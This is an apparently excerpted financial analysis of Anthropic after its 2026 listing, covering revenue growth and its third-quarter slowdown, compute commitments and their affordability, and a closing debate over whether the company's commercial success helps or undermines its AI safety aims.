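| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow every year, even though the 2023 and 2024 models each earned twice what they cost. Amodei compares each model to a small company that made a good investment, and he attributes the losses to starting a much larger one each time.

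The example leaves out the cost of running the models, but a more serious problem is how fast the cost of building them grows. Each model earns twice its cost, while the next costs ten times as much, so the company loses eight times the cost of the previous model every year. It would make a profit only if the next model cost less than twice as much as the previous one. If the next model cost 1.5 times as much, the profit would be half the cost of the previous one.

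Amodei's argument therefore works if training costs eventually grow more slowly, or if each model earns back a much larger multiple of its cost. An investor who accepts the argument still has to believe that one of these things will happen before the money runs out. If the last model, which costs $10 billion, disappoints, the earlier two models' combined profit of $1.1 billion would fall far short of covering its cost.

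Critics object that training isn't an optional investment for a company that must always train the next model. Anthropic's dependence on models released within the past six months supports this objection. If the company stopped training, it could keep selling its existing models at a high margin, but customers would presumably start leaving for better ones within months.

Treating models as assets wouldn't raise reported profit much if the models last only a short time. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on training every quarter and spreads each model's cost over the following year. After a year it would be recording $750 million for each of four models, or $3 billion a quarter, the same as if it had recorded the spending immediately. Spreading the cost raises reported profit only while training budgets are rising, because part of the cost is recorded in later quarters.

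Anthropic's second-quarter profit doesn't depend on Amodei's argument. The quarter's revenue covered its training, salaries, partners' fees and stock-based pay, with $974 million left over. A profit after training is much better evidence for the business than a high margin on each model. It is also easier to lose, because Anthropic decides how much to spend on training and tends to spend more when sales are good. A future operating loss could mean that customers had become less profitable to serve, or that the company had started a very expensive new model. Investors could tell which only if they knew how much of the compute bill went to training and how much to inference.

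## Whether the growth can last

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, about 12 times the $1.382 billion of a year earlier. It grew 47% from the second quarter, compared with 144% the quarter before. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, so a lower percentage alone would mean little, but the number of dollars Anthropic added also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), published by SaaStr, a site about the software business, notes that the amount added had never fallen before.

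| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | 76% | $0.6 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose by 48% in the last quarter of 2025 and then more than doubled in each of the next two quarters, so one quarter of 47% growth doesn't prove that the fast growth is over. But repeating that recovery would be much harder now, because doubling quarterly revenue would take another $17 billion, compared with $2 billion at the end of 2025.

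### Where the slowdown fell

Anthropic's annual revenue run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July, according to Edwards (2026), in *Anthropic’s annual revenue run rate reportedly hits $65 billion*. Between those dates, Futurum Group gives $14 billion in February, $19 billion in March, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May. The latest figure is $81 billion for 31 October. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, calculates that the run rate was about $71 billion a month earlier.

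| Period | Run rate at start and end | Average growth per month | Run rate added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to early April | $9 billion to $30 billion | 46% | $7 billion |
| Early April to late May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 30% | $10 billion |
| Late May to end of July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 17% | $9 billion |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 4.5% | $3 billion |
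| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% | $10 billion |

The monthly figures are approximate because the dates are approximate. Third-quarter revenue in the accounts supports the weak figure for August and September, since it implies growth of about 4% a month after July and annualized revenue of roughly $71 billion by September.

Percentage growth was already falling in the spring, well before anyone wrote about a slowdown. Growth in dollars was much steadier. Anthropic added around $10 billion of run rate a month from April to July, almost none in the next two months, and $10 billion in October. That looks more like linear growth with a two-month pause than the curve optimists projected in the spring.

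Henry Blodget, who writes the newsletter Regenerator, spotted the flat stretch before the filings confirmed it. Anthropic had met investors in mid-October without giving them a September run rate, and in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) suspected that the number was unimpressive. He was right about those two months, but October was much better than his analysis suggested.

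Anthropic would have needed to add another $1.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter to match its second-quarter increase. Several of the explanations people have offered are probably true, but the effects they describe are too small to account for an increase of that size.

### Capacity and the summer

Blodget suggests that Anthropic may not have had enough computers to serve everyone who wanted Claude, which he calls a "high-quality problem". Rijo's report that Anthropic paid extra for $5 billion of short-term compute gives this some support, since a company with idle machines would be unlikely to do that.

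But Anthropic's spending on compute rose by nearly 80% from the second quarter to the third, while its revenue rose by 47%. Some of the extra spending went to higher compute prices and training, so this doesn't rule out a compute shortage. Anthropic also lowered its own prices, which would be odd if customers already wanted more than it could supply. It may have lost some sales to a shortage in particular weeks, but a shortage probably wasn't the main cause.

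Summer holidays are another possible explanation for the missing $1.4 billion. Mowshowitz mentions claims that use drops in the third quarter, and programmers do use Claude less when they are on holiday. SaaStr compared this with the only seasonal dip that has data, the December holidays, when use fell by about 20% for two weeks. A dip like that costs about 3% of a quarter's revenue. The missing $1.4 billion is about 8%, so a summer dip would have had to cost more than twice as much revenue to explain it.

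Spending records from Ramp, the corporate card company, are slightly more consistent with a summer effect. The 1% of its customers that spend most on AI per employee cut that spending by 13% in August and restored most of it in September, as they might if the dip were due to holidays. But Anthropic's total revenue can't have fallen that far. If it had dropped 13% from July to August, Anthropic would have needed $6.8 billion in September to reach the quarter's total. That is an annual pace of $82 billion, slightly more than Anthropic reported a month later.

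### Weaker models and stronger rivals

Mowshowitz puts more weight on the models. Besides the poor reception of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, he points to data-retention issues with Fable, a more expensive Claude model for long and demanding projects. Anthropic discusses those issues in its S-1. In late October, he wrote that growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter, and the $81 billion run rate published two weeks later supports that forecast so far. The timing also fits his view that customers respond to the quality of the latest model, since Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September.

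Rivals were improving over the same months. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) links the slower growth to fierce competition from OpenAI and to cheaper models, many of them Chinese. *Anthropic与OpenAI收入增速不及预期* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, dates OpenAI's recovery to its release of a model in July. In September the share of Ramp's business customers paying OpenAI rose 1.1 percentage points to 40.6%, while the share paying Anthropic rose 0.25 points to 43.8%.

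OpenAI's revenue is stronger evidence that demand for leading AI models held up over the summer. It grew by about $1 billion in the second quarter and $3.3 billion in the third. Together, the two companies added $7.8 billion in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third. Anthropic's share of the combined increase fell from 87% to 62% as customers gave more of their new spending to OpenAI. The companies count partner sales differently, but the pattern is the same after taking partners' fees out of Anthropic's figures.

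The pattern then reversed, with Anthropic's run rate rising by $10 billion in October while OpenAI's was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. Sacra describes companies that use both suppliers and move work between them as new releases change which model is best at a given task. If the market works this way, Anthropic's growth will be uneven for as long as the best model keeps changing, and a bad summer or a good October will be a poor guide to the following year.

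Google's part in this is harder to establish, because neither its advantages nor its reported discounts are evidence that many customers left Claude for Gemini in the third quarter. Google has its own chips and data centres, which can make its models cheaper to run, and it can build them into products that businesses already use. *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names Google, along with Meta and the Chinese labs, as a source of heavily discounted models.

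Some of Anthropic's large customers are also becoming its competitors. Meta and Microsoft, both important buyers of Claude, have begun to rely more on AI tools they built themselves, according to Huxiu. Anthropic's five largest customers appear to have added about $2 billion to its revenue in the second quarter but only $0.2 billion in the third, while all other customers added $4.8 billion and then $5.2 billion. If so, those five account for the whole fall in added revenue. The estimate assumes that they made up the same share of revenue in the first quarter as in the second. Anthropic hasn't named them, so the link to Meta and Microsoft is a guess.

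Anthropic may also have turned away some revenue, as Huxiu reports that it restricted business related to distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules in any way supplied 5% to 7% of revenue over nine months, and many were evidently still paying, so enforcement can explain only part of the missing $1.4 billion.

### Cheap models and heavy users

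The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, so any company with suitable computers can run it. Several suppliers can then sell access to the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Moonshot released a very large open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Sacra notes that American suppliers such as Fireworks host it in the United States and keep none of the customer's data, which removes two common objections to using a Chinese model.

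Blodget thinks companies are moving some of their work to cheap open-weight models. Wallstreetcn cites Ramp data in which AI use keeps growing quickly while spending is flat at best, as one would expect if easy work were going to those models. But Anthropic still took 60.5% of what Ramp's customers spent on tokens in the week ending 23 October. Open-weight models may be handling a lot of text while taking little of that spending directly, and they may hurt Anthropic more by forcing it to lower its prices.

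The last explanation is that the heaviest users, especially programmers, already have about as much Claude as they can use. SaaStr comes closest to making this argument. In September the top 1% of firms on Ramp spent $9,568 per employee on AI, compared with $15.70 at the median firm. Ramp has found that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If one of those firms stopped using AI, about 600 median firms of the same size would have to start using it to replace the revenue.

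Spending is just as uneven inside companies. The top 5% of Claude Code users each cost their employers roughly $1,500 a month, about 20 times as much as the average business user who doesn't use Claude Code.

These heavy spenders' bills peaked in July and were still 3% lower in September. Some of their spring spending was probably waste. An anonymous consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month because it set no limits on its employees' use of Claude (cited in Willison 2026). If the story is true, that one mistake equaled about 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue, and the client presumably didn't repeat it. A few similar cases would have inflated second-quarter revenue and made the third quarter look worse by comparison.

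Still, the evidence for saturation is thin. Ramp warns that its top 1% is a small group with volatile spending, and that its customers are disproportionately start-ups and technology firms. Spending per employee in the top 10% rose by about 10% in September alone. The $10 billion of new run rate in October would also be strange in a saturated market.

Competition from OpenAI is the strongest explanation because it accounts for the timing of both the slowdown and the recovery. Lower prices are the second strongest, and they may last longer than any one rival's good quarter.

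### Price times volume

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, attributes the slowdown in spending mainly to falling prices for the best models. Anthropic's estimate of $600 million in lost revenue covers contractual discounts and price reductions on new model versions, according to Nolan. If customers had bought just as much at the old prices, Anthropic would have added $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so price cuts would account for about two-fifths of the missing $1.4 billion. Some customers would have bought less, so the true share is probably smaller.

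Revenue from metered use is price multiplied by usage. If a company cuts its price by 20%, customers must use 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much to keep revenue level. In general, a price cut of *c* requires usage to grow by *c* ÷ (1 − *c*). The last column shows how much usage would have to grow to offset the cut and also raise revenue by 47%.

| Cut in price | Growth in use that keeps revenue level | Growth in use that raises revenue by 47% |
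|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 3.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 11% | 63% |
| 20% | 25% | 83% |
| 40% | 67% | 145% |
| 50% | 100% | 193% |

The top row roughly matches the third quarter, since $600 million is 3.4% of what revenue would have been without the cuts. By that measure, the amount of Claude customers bought rose about 52% in three months. The lower rows require much more growth, because the growth needed rises faster than the cut.

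A price cut of 3.4% is hard to reconcile with talk of collapsing prices. Wallstreetcn, for example, cites an index on which the price of Anthropic's tokens has fallen to a record low. Part of the explanation may be that customers can pay less without any price cut by choosing a cheaper model. At the rates Sacra lists, a job that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $7.50 on Fable 5.1, $3 on Opus 5.5 and $1.50 on Sonnet 5.5. Going by Anthropic's description, its $600 million figure wouldn't include what a customer saves by moving that job from Opus to Sonnet, or by using a new model that finishes it with fewer tokens.

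Anthropic's heaviest spenders cut back in August, before Opus 5.5 came out, so the model's 40% lower cost per task, which SaaStr uses to explain why their spending stalled, can't be the full explanation. Rivals' price cuts or Anthropic's earlier discounts are more likely causes. The fourth quarter will be the first to show the full effect of the cheaper model.

Revenue grew by about 14% in October, when Opus 5.5 was already on sale, which is some reason for optimism. When a task becomes much cheaper, people often find many more reasons to do it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the observation that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. A company that wants 1,000 contracts reviewed may have 5,000 reviewed once the price falls, but the number of contracts it has is limited.

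### Two paths to September 2027

Continuing Anthropic's third-quarter growth could mean that revenue keeps rising by 47% a quarter or that it keeps rising by $5.4 billion a quarter.

| Quarter | 47% growth each quarter | $5.4 billion added each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2026 | $24.9 billion | $22.4 billion |
| First, 2027 | $36.5 billion | $27.8 billion |
| Second, 2027 | $53.6 billion | $33.2 billion |
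| Third, 2027 | $78.6 billion | $38.6 billion |
| Four quarters together | $194 billion | $122 billion |

After a year, quarterly revenue on the higher path is double that on the lower one, and the totals for the year differ by $72 billion. Even the lower path is very fast growth for a company this size, though its percentage growth would fall from 32% in the first of the four quarters to 16% in the last. Revenue could also fall below both paths. If it stayed at October's pace, the year's total would be $81 billion, and it could be lower still if customers who pay by use cut back. Ehsan reports that Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

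The fourth quarter already looks closer to the lower path. October brought in about $6.7 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 10% a month in November and December to reach the lower path's $22.4 billion, and by about 21% a month to reach the higher path's $24.9 billion. If it grew at October's rate in both months, the quarter would total $23.2 billion. According to a Reuters report cited by Huxiu, Anthropic told investors in October that it still expected a run rate of $110 billion by year-end. Even that would bring the quarter to only about $23.8 billion.

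The year-end run rate will be a poor guide to underlying sales because it covers 28 days, nearly half of which will fall in the holidays. A repeat of last December's dip could lower the figure by about 8%, so a run rate of $100 billion on 31 December might mean that underlying sales had come close to the target.

First-quarter revenue will be much more informative, because the paths will be nearly $9 billion apart by then. Anthropic has been listed since 19 November, so it now has to publish these results. Its registration statement classes it as a non-accelerated filer. Such companies normally have until the end of March to file an annual report and until mid-May to file first-quarter accounts, although large companies tend to announce results sooner.

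Between those reports, investors can watch how much run rate Anthropic adds each month. To keep adding $5.4 billion of revenue each quarter, it would have to add about $7 billion of run rate every month. To keep growing by 47% a quarter, it would have to add about $11 billion a month this winter and more than $30 billion a month by next summer. The $10 billion added in October is compatible with either path, but if Anthropic is still adding $10 billion a month in the spring, that would rule out the higher one. Slower growth in the first months of 2027 might also reflect Anthropic's decision in November to pause general release of new frontier models, so it would be a weaker sign of customer demand.

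Two other numbers would help explain why growth continues or slows. If the next estimate of what price cuts cost rises from $600 million to several billion while revenue keeps growing, customers are responding to lower prices by using much more. The five largest customers' share of revenue was 21% in the third quarter. If that share keeps falling while total revenue grows quickly, Anthropic is replacing its earliest heavy users with new ones. Many customers could become those new heavy users, since the number bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September.

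Net revenue retention will be less helpful, because the 900% that Anthropic reported for September is almost certain to fall on either path. Total revenue in the third quarter of 2027 would be 4.6 times this year's on the higher path and 2.3 times on the lower one. Older customers' spending can't grow faster than that, because the total also includes new customers.

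## Whether revenue can cover the compute contracts

Anthropic has already agreed to buy or lease so much compute that it can't cut its costs as quickly as its customers can cut their spending, which makes a slowdown more dangerous. In the amended S-1 of 2 November, Anthropic put its commitments at $895.4 billion. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of the total is for compute and the infrastructure that supports it.

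The total is 78 times second-quarter revenue, though Anthropic has until 2045 to pay it. In October the company left the total blank, and readers' estimates of it varied widely. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a range starting at $542 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

### When the money is due

Anthropic gives one figure for the first year and another for the total through the end of 2030. The middle row of the table is the difference between them.

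| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Payments probably won't be spread evenly within each period. The largest cloud contracts end in 2033 and 2036, so much of the last $449.3 billion is likely to come due in the early 2030s.

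The amended S-1 also has a year-by-year table, but it leaves out leases that have not started and some later purchases. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the table's first entries as $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. With the missing items added, Anthropic's longer-term contracts come to about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027.

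Nearly a quarter of all the commitments, $213.8 billion, may never fall due, because they depend on a supplier getting its financing, buildings or approvals, or because one side has a right to end them. But only $4.3 billion of that is due by September 2027, so even if none of it fell due, Anthropic would owe almost as much in the first year.

Those two amounts make up $50.1 billion of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic first reported for the year. The other $19.7 billion is close to what it would owe SpaceX up to the earliest dates it could leave. If the $19.7 billion covers only those payments, keeping SpaceX's machines until September 2027 would add about $16 billion, and the year's bill would be nearer $87 billion than $71 billion.

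### The main contracts

Several of the contracts have grown since the companies announced them. The table gives the terms in Anthropic's autumn filings.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
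| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | A breach by Microsoft, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads them evenly over the length of each contract and gets about $34 billion a year. Anthropic owes this money even if it leaves the machines idle. If it had to spend $11 billion with Amazon and used only $8 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $3 billion.

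Anthropic's payments, however, depend on when the computing capacity is delivered. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late. Such delays could postpone both Anthropic's payments and the sales Anthropic hoped to make from the machines.

In April, Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described the Amazon deal as $100 billion for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Data centre capacity is measured by the electricity the site can draw, and a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to inter.capital, Google and Broadcom agreed the same month to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips (TPUs) between 2027 and 2031.

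Anthropic has since disclosed a commitment to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, which may overlap with the April deal. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations. The Google minimum in the table above is separate and rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the October and November filings.

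The SpaceX contract has changed most. As of June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and either company could give 90 days' notice after three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares those terms with the ones Anthropic filed in October. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should be in December. The earliest exits from the two main agreements are in April 2027 and at the end of May.

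SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.03 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That is close to the $5 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute in the quarter, so SpaceX probably provided most of that compute.

The exit clause may serve SpaceX as well as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers for the machines. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would be paying SpaceX $37 billion a year, almost as much as Anthropic's annualized spending on all compute in the third quarter. If SpaceX took the machines back before Anthropic's other capacity was ready, Anthropic could lack the compute to serve its customers.

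Anthropic plans to replace such capacity with Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Partners find the sites, arrange the power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest, or about $25 billion a year. Anthropic wants to depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and could put their own computing needs first.

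Anthropic also has contracts with smaller cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that Anthropic rents more of its computing than OpenAI, which more often buys chips and servers. Renting avoids a large upfront payment, but a company with a long rental contract can't sell the machines to raise money if it no longer needs them.

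### Customers can leave sooner

Anthropic made a profit in the second quarter in large part because sales grew much faster than the cost of the compute it had already reserved.

If Anthropic couldn't reduce its compute costs, a 20% fall in revenue would raise them from the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue to about 73 cents. A 20% price cut would have the same effect if customers used Claude as much as before, and Anthropic warns investors that lower token prices could reduce its ratio of revenue to compute.

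Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future service, about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay for its commitments in the following year and 1.5% of its total commitments. Anthropic wrote in the S-1 that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

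Kahn reports that Anthropic has been trying to narrow the gap by offering large customers lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. These contracts shift some of Anthropic's risk to the customers. They help only if customers commit to much larger sums than they have so far, and a customer who expects prices to keep falling has good reason to refuse.

Although customers are free to leave, their rising spending so far suggests they may stay. But Anthropic's supplier contracts last much longer than its record with these customers. The Amazon contract has more than nine years left, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from spending that began less than a year ago.

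### Paying for the first year

The next table compares the $70.7 billion due by September 2027 with Anthropic's recent results and the money it has available.

| Measure | Amount | $70.7 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue at an annual rate | $67.8 billion | 104% |
| Run rate at the end of October | $81 billion | 87% |
| Third-quarter compute spending at an annual rate | $39.4 billion | 179% |
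| Liquidity on 30 September | $146.6 billion | 48% |
| Liquidity plus money raised in November | $264 billion | 27% |

Anthropic could quickly draw on $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and an unused credit line of about $15 billion.

In November, Anthropic raised $91.6 billion from its public offering, more than the $79 billion it had expected, after the banks handling the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares. It received a further $26.0 billion from the private sale. Both figures, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, are before fees.

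Anthropic could therefore pay the first year's compute bills more than three times over without any revenue, although it would also have to pay salaries and other costs.

Whether Anthropic can pay for these commitments out of revenue depends on growth. If revenue stayed at October's pace, they would take 87 cents of every dollar. If Anthropic kept adding $5.4 billion of revenue a quarter, its revenue for the year would be about $122 billion and the share would be 58 cents, the same as in the third quarter. Keeping the SpaceX contract for the whole year would raise that to about 71 cents. If revenue grew 47% a quarter, the share would fall to 36 cents, or about 45 cents with SpaceX. These ratios are approximate because a company can pay for compute in one quarter and record the cost in another.

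Anthropic can also draw on financing offered by Broadcom, Google and Amazon, which totaled up to $77 billion in the October filing. Google's $20 billion share may now be smaller. Google could reduce it by up to $10 billion if it bought shares alongside the public offering, and it took part in November's private sale.

These lines are less dependable than cash because Google can postpone the part that depends on Anthropic's revenue. That money would be hardest to get in a slump, when Anthropic would need it most.

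### Revenue needed in later years

The commitments become harder to cover after September 2027, when they average $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. If Anthropic spends 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need $234 billion of revenue a year to cover them ($117 billion ÷ 0.50). At 60 cents, it would need $195 billion.

Those ratios are close to the second quarter's 48 cents and the third quarter's 58 cents. Anthropic made an operating profit at 48 cents and would have made one at 58 cents without its donation matching, so either figure is a reasonable test of whether it could break even.

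| Assumption | Yearly commitments | Revenue needed at 50 cents | Revenue needed at 60 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $71 billion | $141 billion | $118 billion |
| Average, October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion | $234 billion | $195 billion |
| 2030 alone, if payments rise steadily | $140 billion | $280 billion | $233 billion |
| Average to December 2030 without the conditional contracts | $88 billion | $176 billion | $147 billion |

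The last row assumes that the conditional contracts are spread over time in the same way as the rest, which may be wrong.

Revenue of $195 billion to $234 billion is about three times the third quarter's annual rate. The middle of that period is May 2029, so Anthropic's revenue would need to grow by 47% to 57% a year until then. It grew by 47%, or $5.4 billion, in the third quarter alone. Even if it kept growing by only $5.4 billion a quarter, revenue would be about $230 billion in 2028.

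By this measure, the commitments are less reckless than the $900.9 billion total suggests. Covering them doesn't require a return to the spring's growth, but it does require two more years of growth at roughly the summer's pace in dollars. That would add about $86 billion to Anthropic's yearly revenue each year, more than a fifth of Alphabet's total revenue, and Anthropic would have to sustain it while its rivals were cutting prices.

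### The case for committing early

Anthropic's main defence is that waiting costs more because short-term compute carries a premium. Nolan suggests this may explain why Anthropic is locking in so much capacity.

Suppose a block of compute costs $100 million under a long contract, or $150 million if Anthropic waits and rents it at short notice. Committing costs $100 million whether or not Anthropic needs the block, while waiting costs an average of $150 million times the chance of needing it. Anthropic should therefore commit if that chance is above two in three. If short-term compute cost only 13% more than the contract, the chance would have to be at least 88%.

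Committing to compute in advance makes much more sense if Anthropic can't rent more at short notice, because it would lose any sales it lacked the compute to serve. At the reported margin of roughly 80% for serving customers, $100 million of compute brings in $500 million of revenue. Ignoring other costs, that compute would cover its cost on average even if there were only a one in five chance of using it. A company that believes compute is scarce will therefore sign for far more than it expects to need.

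There is some evidence that compute is scarce. Anthropic describes the market as "intensely competitive" and was willing to pay a premium all summer. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic would need more than its commitments of roughly $800 billion. But a shortage probably wasn't the main cause of the third-quarter slowdown, so more compute might not have increased sales much in those months.

Anthropic can also move work between different makers' chips, using software it spent years developing. This makes a long contract with one supplier less risky, because Anthropic can fill that supplier's machines first and cut back wherever it has no minimum to meet. This flexibility doesn't help if total demand falls.

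The calculation for a single block also ignores that the blocks would tend to become unprofitable together. If customers moved to a better model from OpenAI, Anthropic would have idle machines at several suppliers and owe minimum payments on most of them.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue it would produce. Arranging too little would send customers to competitors, and arranging too much could leave the company unable to pay. He has also warned that misjudging growth by a year could ruin a lab.

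Misjudging growth by a year is so dangerous because these companies plan to grow very fast. For example, a lab with $10 billion of revenue that expects to grow tenfold in a year might sign contracts for $50 billion of compute, half of the $100 billion it expects to earn. If the growth comes a year late, it owes $50 billion and has only $10 billion of revenue. A lab that expected its revenue to double would have signed for $10 billion, so the same delay would leave it owing all of its revenue.

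Anthropic is now closer to the second lab than the first. If its compute commitments rise steadily, it will owe about $93 billion in the year to September 2028. If its quarterly revenue kept growing by $5.4 billion each quarter, revenue for that year would be $208 billion, and compute would take 44% of it. If the same growth came a year late, revenue would be $122 billion and compute would take 76%. Anthropic would then probably make an operating loss, but it has more than enough cash to cover one.

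Amodei said at DealBook that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. That is reassuring if the forecasts are good. But he said this before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, and the company may have become bolder after revenue beat its expectations in the spring.

A harsher test is to assume that revenue stops growing. Anthropic's cash costs other than compute were about $18 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic would fall short by about $8 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $54 billion a year after that. By the end of 2030 it would have used about $185 billion of its $264 billion. If revenue instead halved in October 2027 and stayed at that level, the money would last until about the middle of 2030.

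Both estimates count the unused credit line as available and leave out interest and further financing. They also assume that Anthropic signs no new compute contracts. That would be difficult because its customers mostly buy models less than six months old, so Anthropic might have to choose between saving cash and training the models that could win those customers back.

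## Whether the revenue helps or harms Anthropic's safety aims

Anthropic must keep training better models to hold on to its customers, and its leaders think such models could become extremely dangerous. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. People who take that risk seriously disagree about whether Anthropic's commercial success makes a disaster more or less likely.

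### The case that revenue pays for safety

Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI, including how they test their models and whether they are willing to hold one back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company can also make its rivals more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals copy a safety practice because it helps them recruit staff, win customers or get better press.

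Recruitment is his main example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

Revenue matters to Anthropic's safety aims because researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have access to them, and those models cost billions of dollars to train. In the second quarter, revenue covered all of Anthropic's operating costs, including research, for the first time. Amodei also thinks a leading company has more influence over the others.

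He admits that leading speeds up the whole field, and adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. That weakens the case for chasing revenue. If a company in second place keeps most of the leader's influence, Anthropic could give up part of its lead with little harm to safety. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly objects that Anthropic's pursuit of very capable AI encourages others to race, and that its safety practices are too weak to make up for this.

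Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped, others would carry on, including authoritarian states. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrated the argument with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops the most powerful AI and a 60% chance when a rival does, stopping alone would seem to make a good outcome less likely.

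But Anthropic might stay in the race and lose. If it has an even chance of winning, the chance of a good outcome is 70%, halfway between 80% if it wins and 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic's departure would slow its rivals enough to raise the chance of a good outcome under them from 60% to 70%, it gains nothing by staying. If its example makes rivals safer and raises that chance to 66% while it competes, staying gives a 73% chance overall. The answer therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds its rivals up and how much more careful it makes them, and both are very hard to measure.

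### The case that revenue binds Anthropic to the race

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They object that the company warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

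*AISN #86*, the centre's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development, also signed. Such a mixed group is unlikely to agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement also doesn't rule out that Anthropic is safer than its rivals, since the signatories say those companies are racing too and single out Anthropic for its branding.

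*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three more specific charges from CAIS: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

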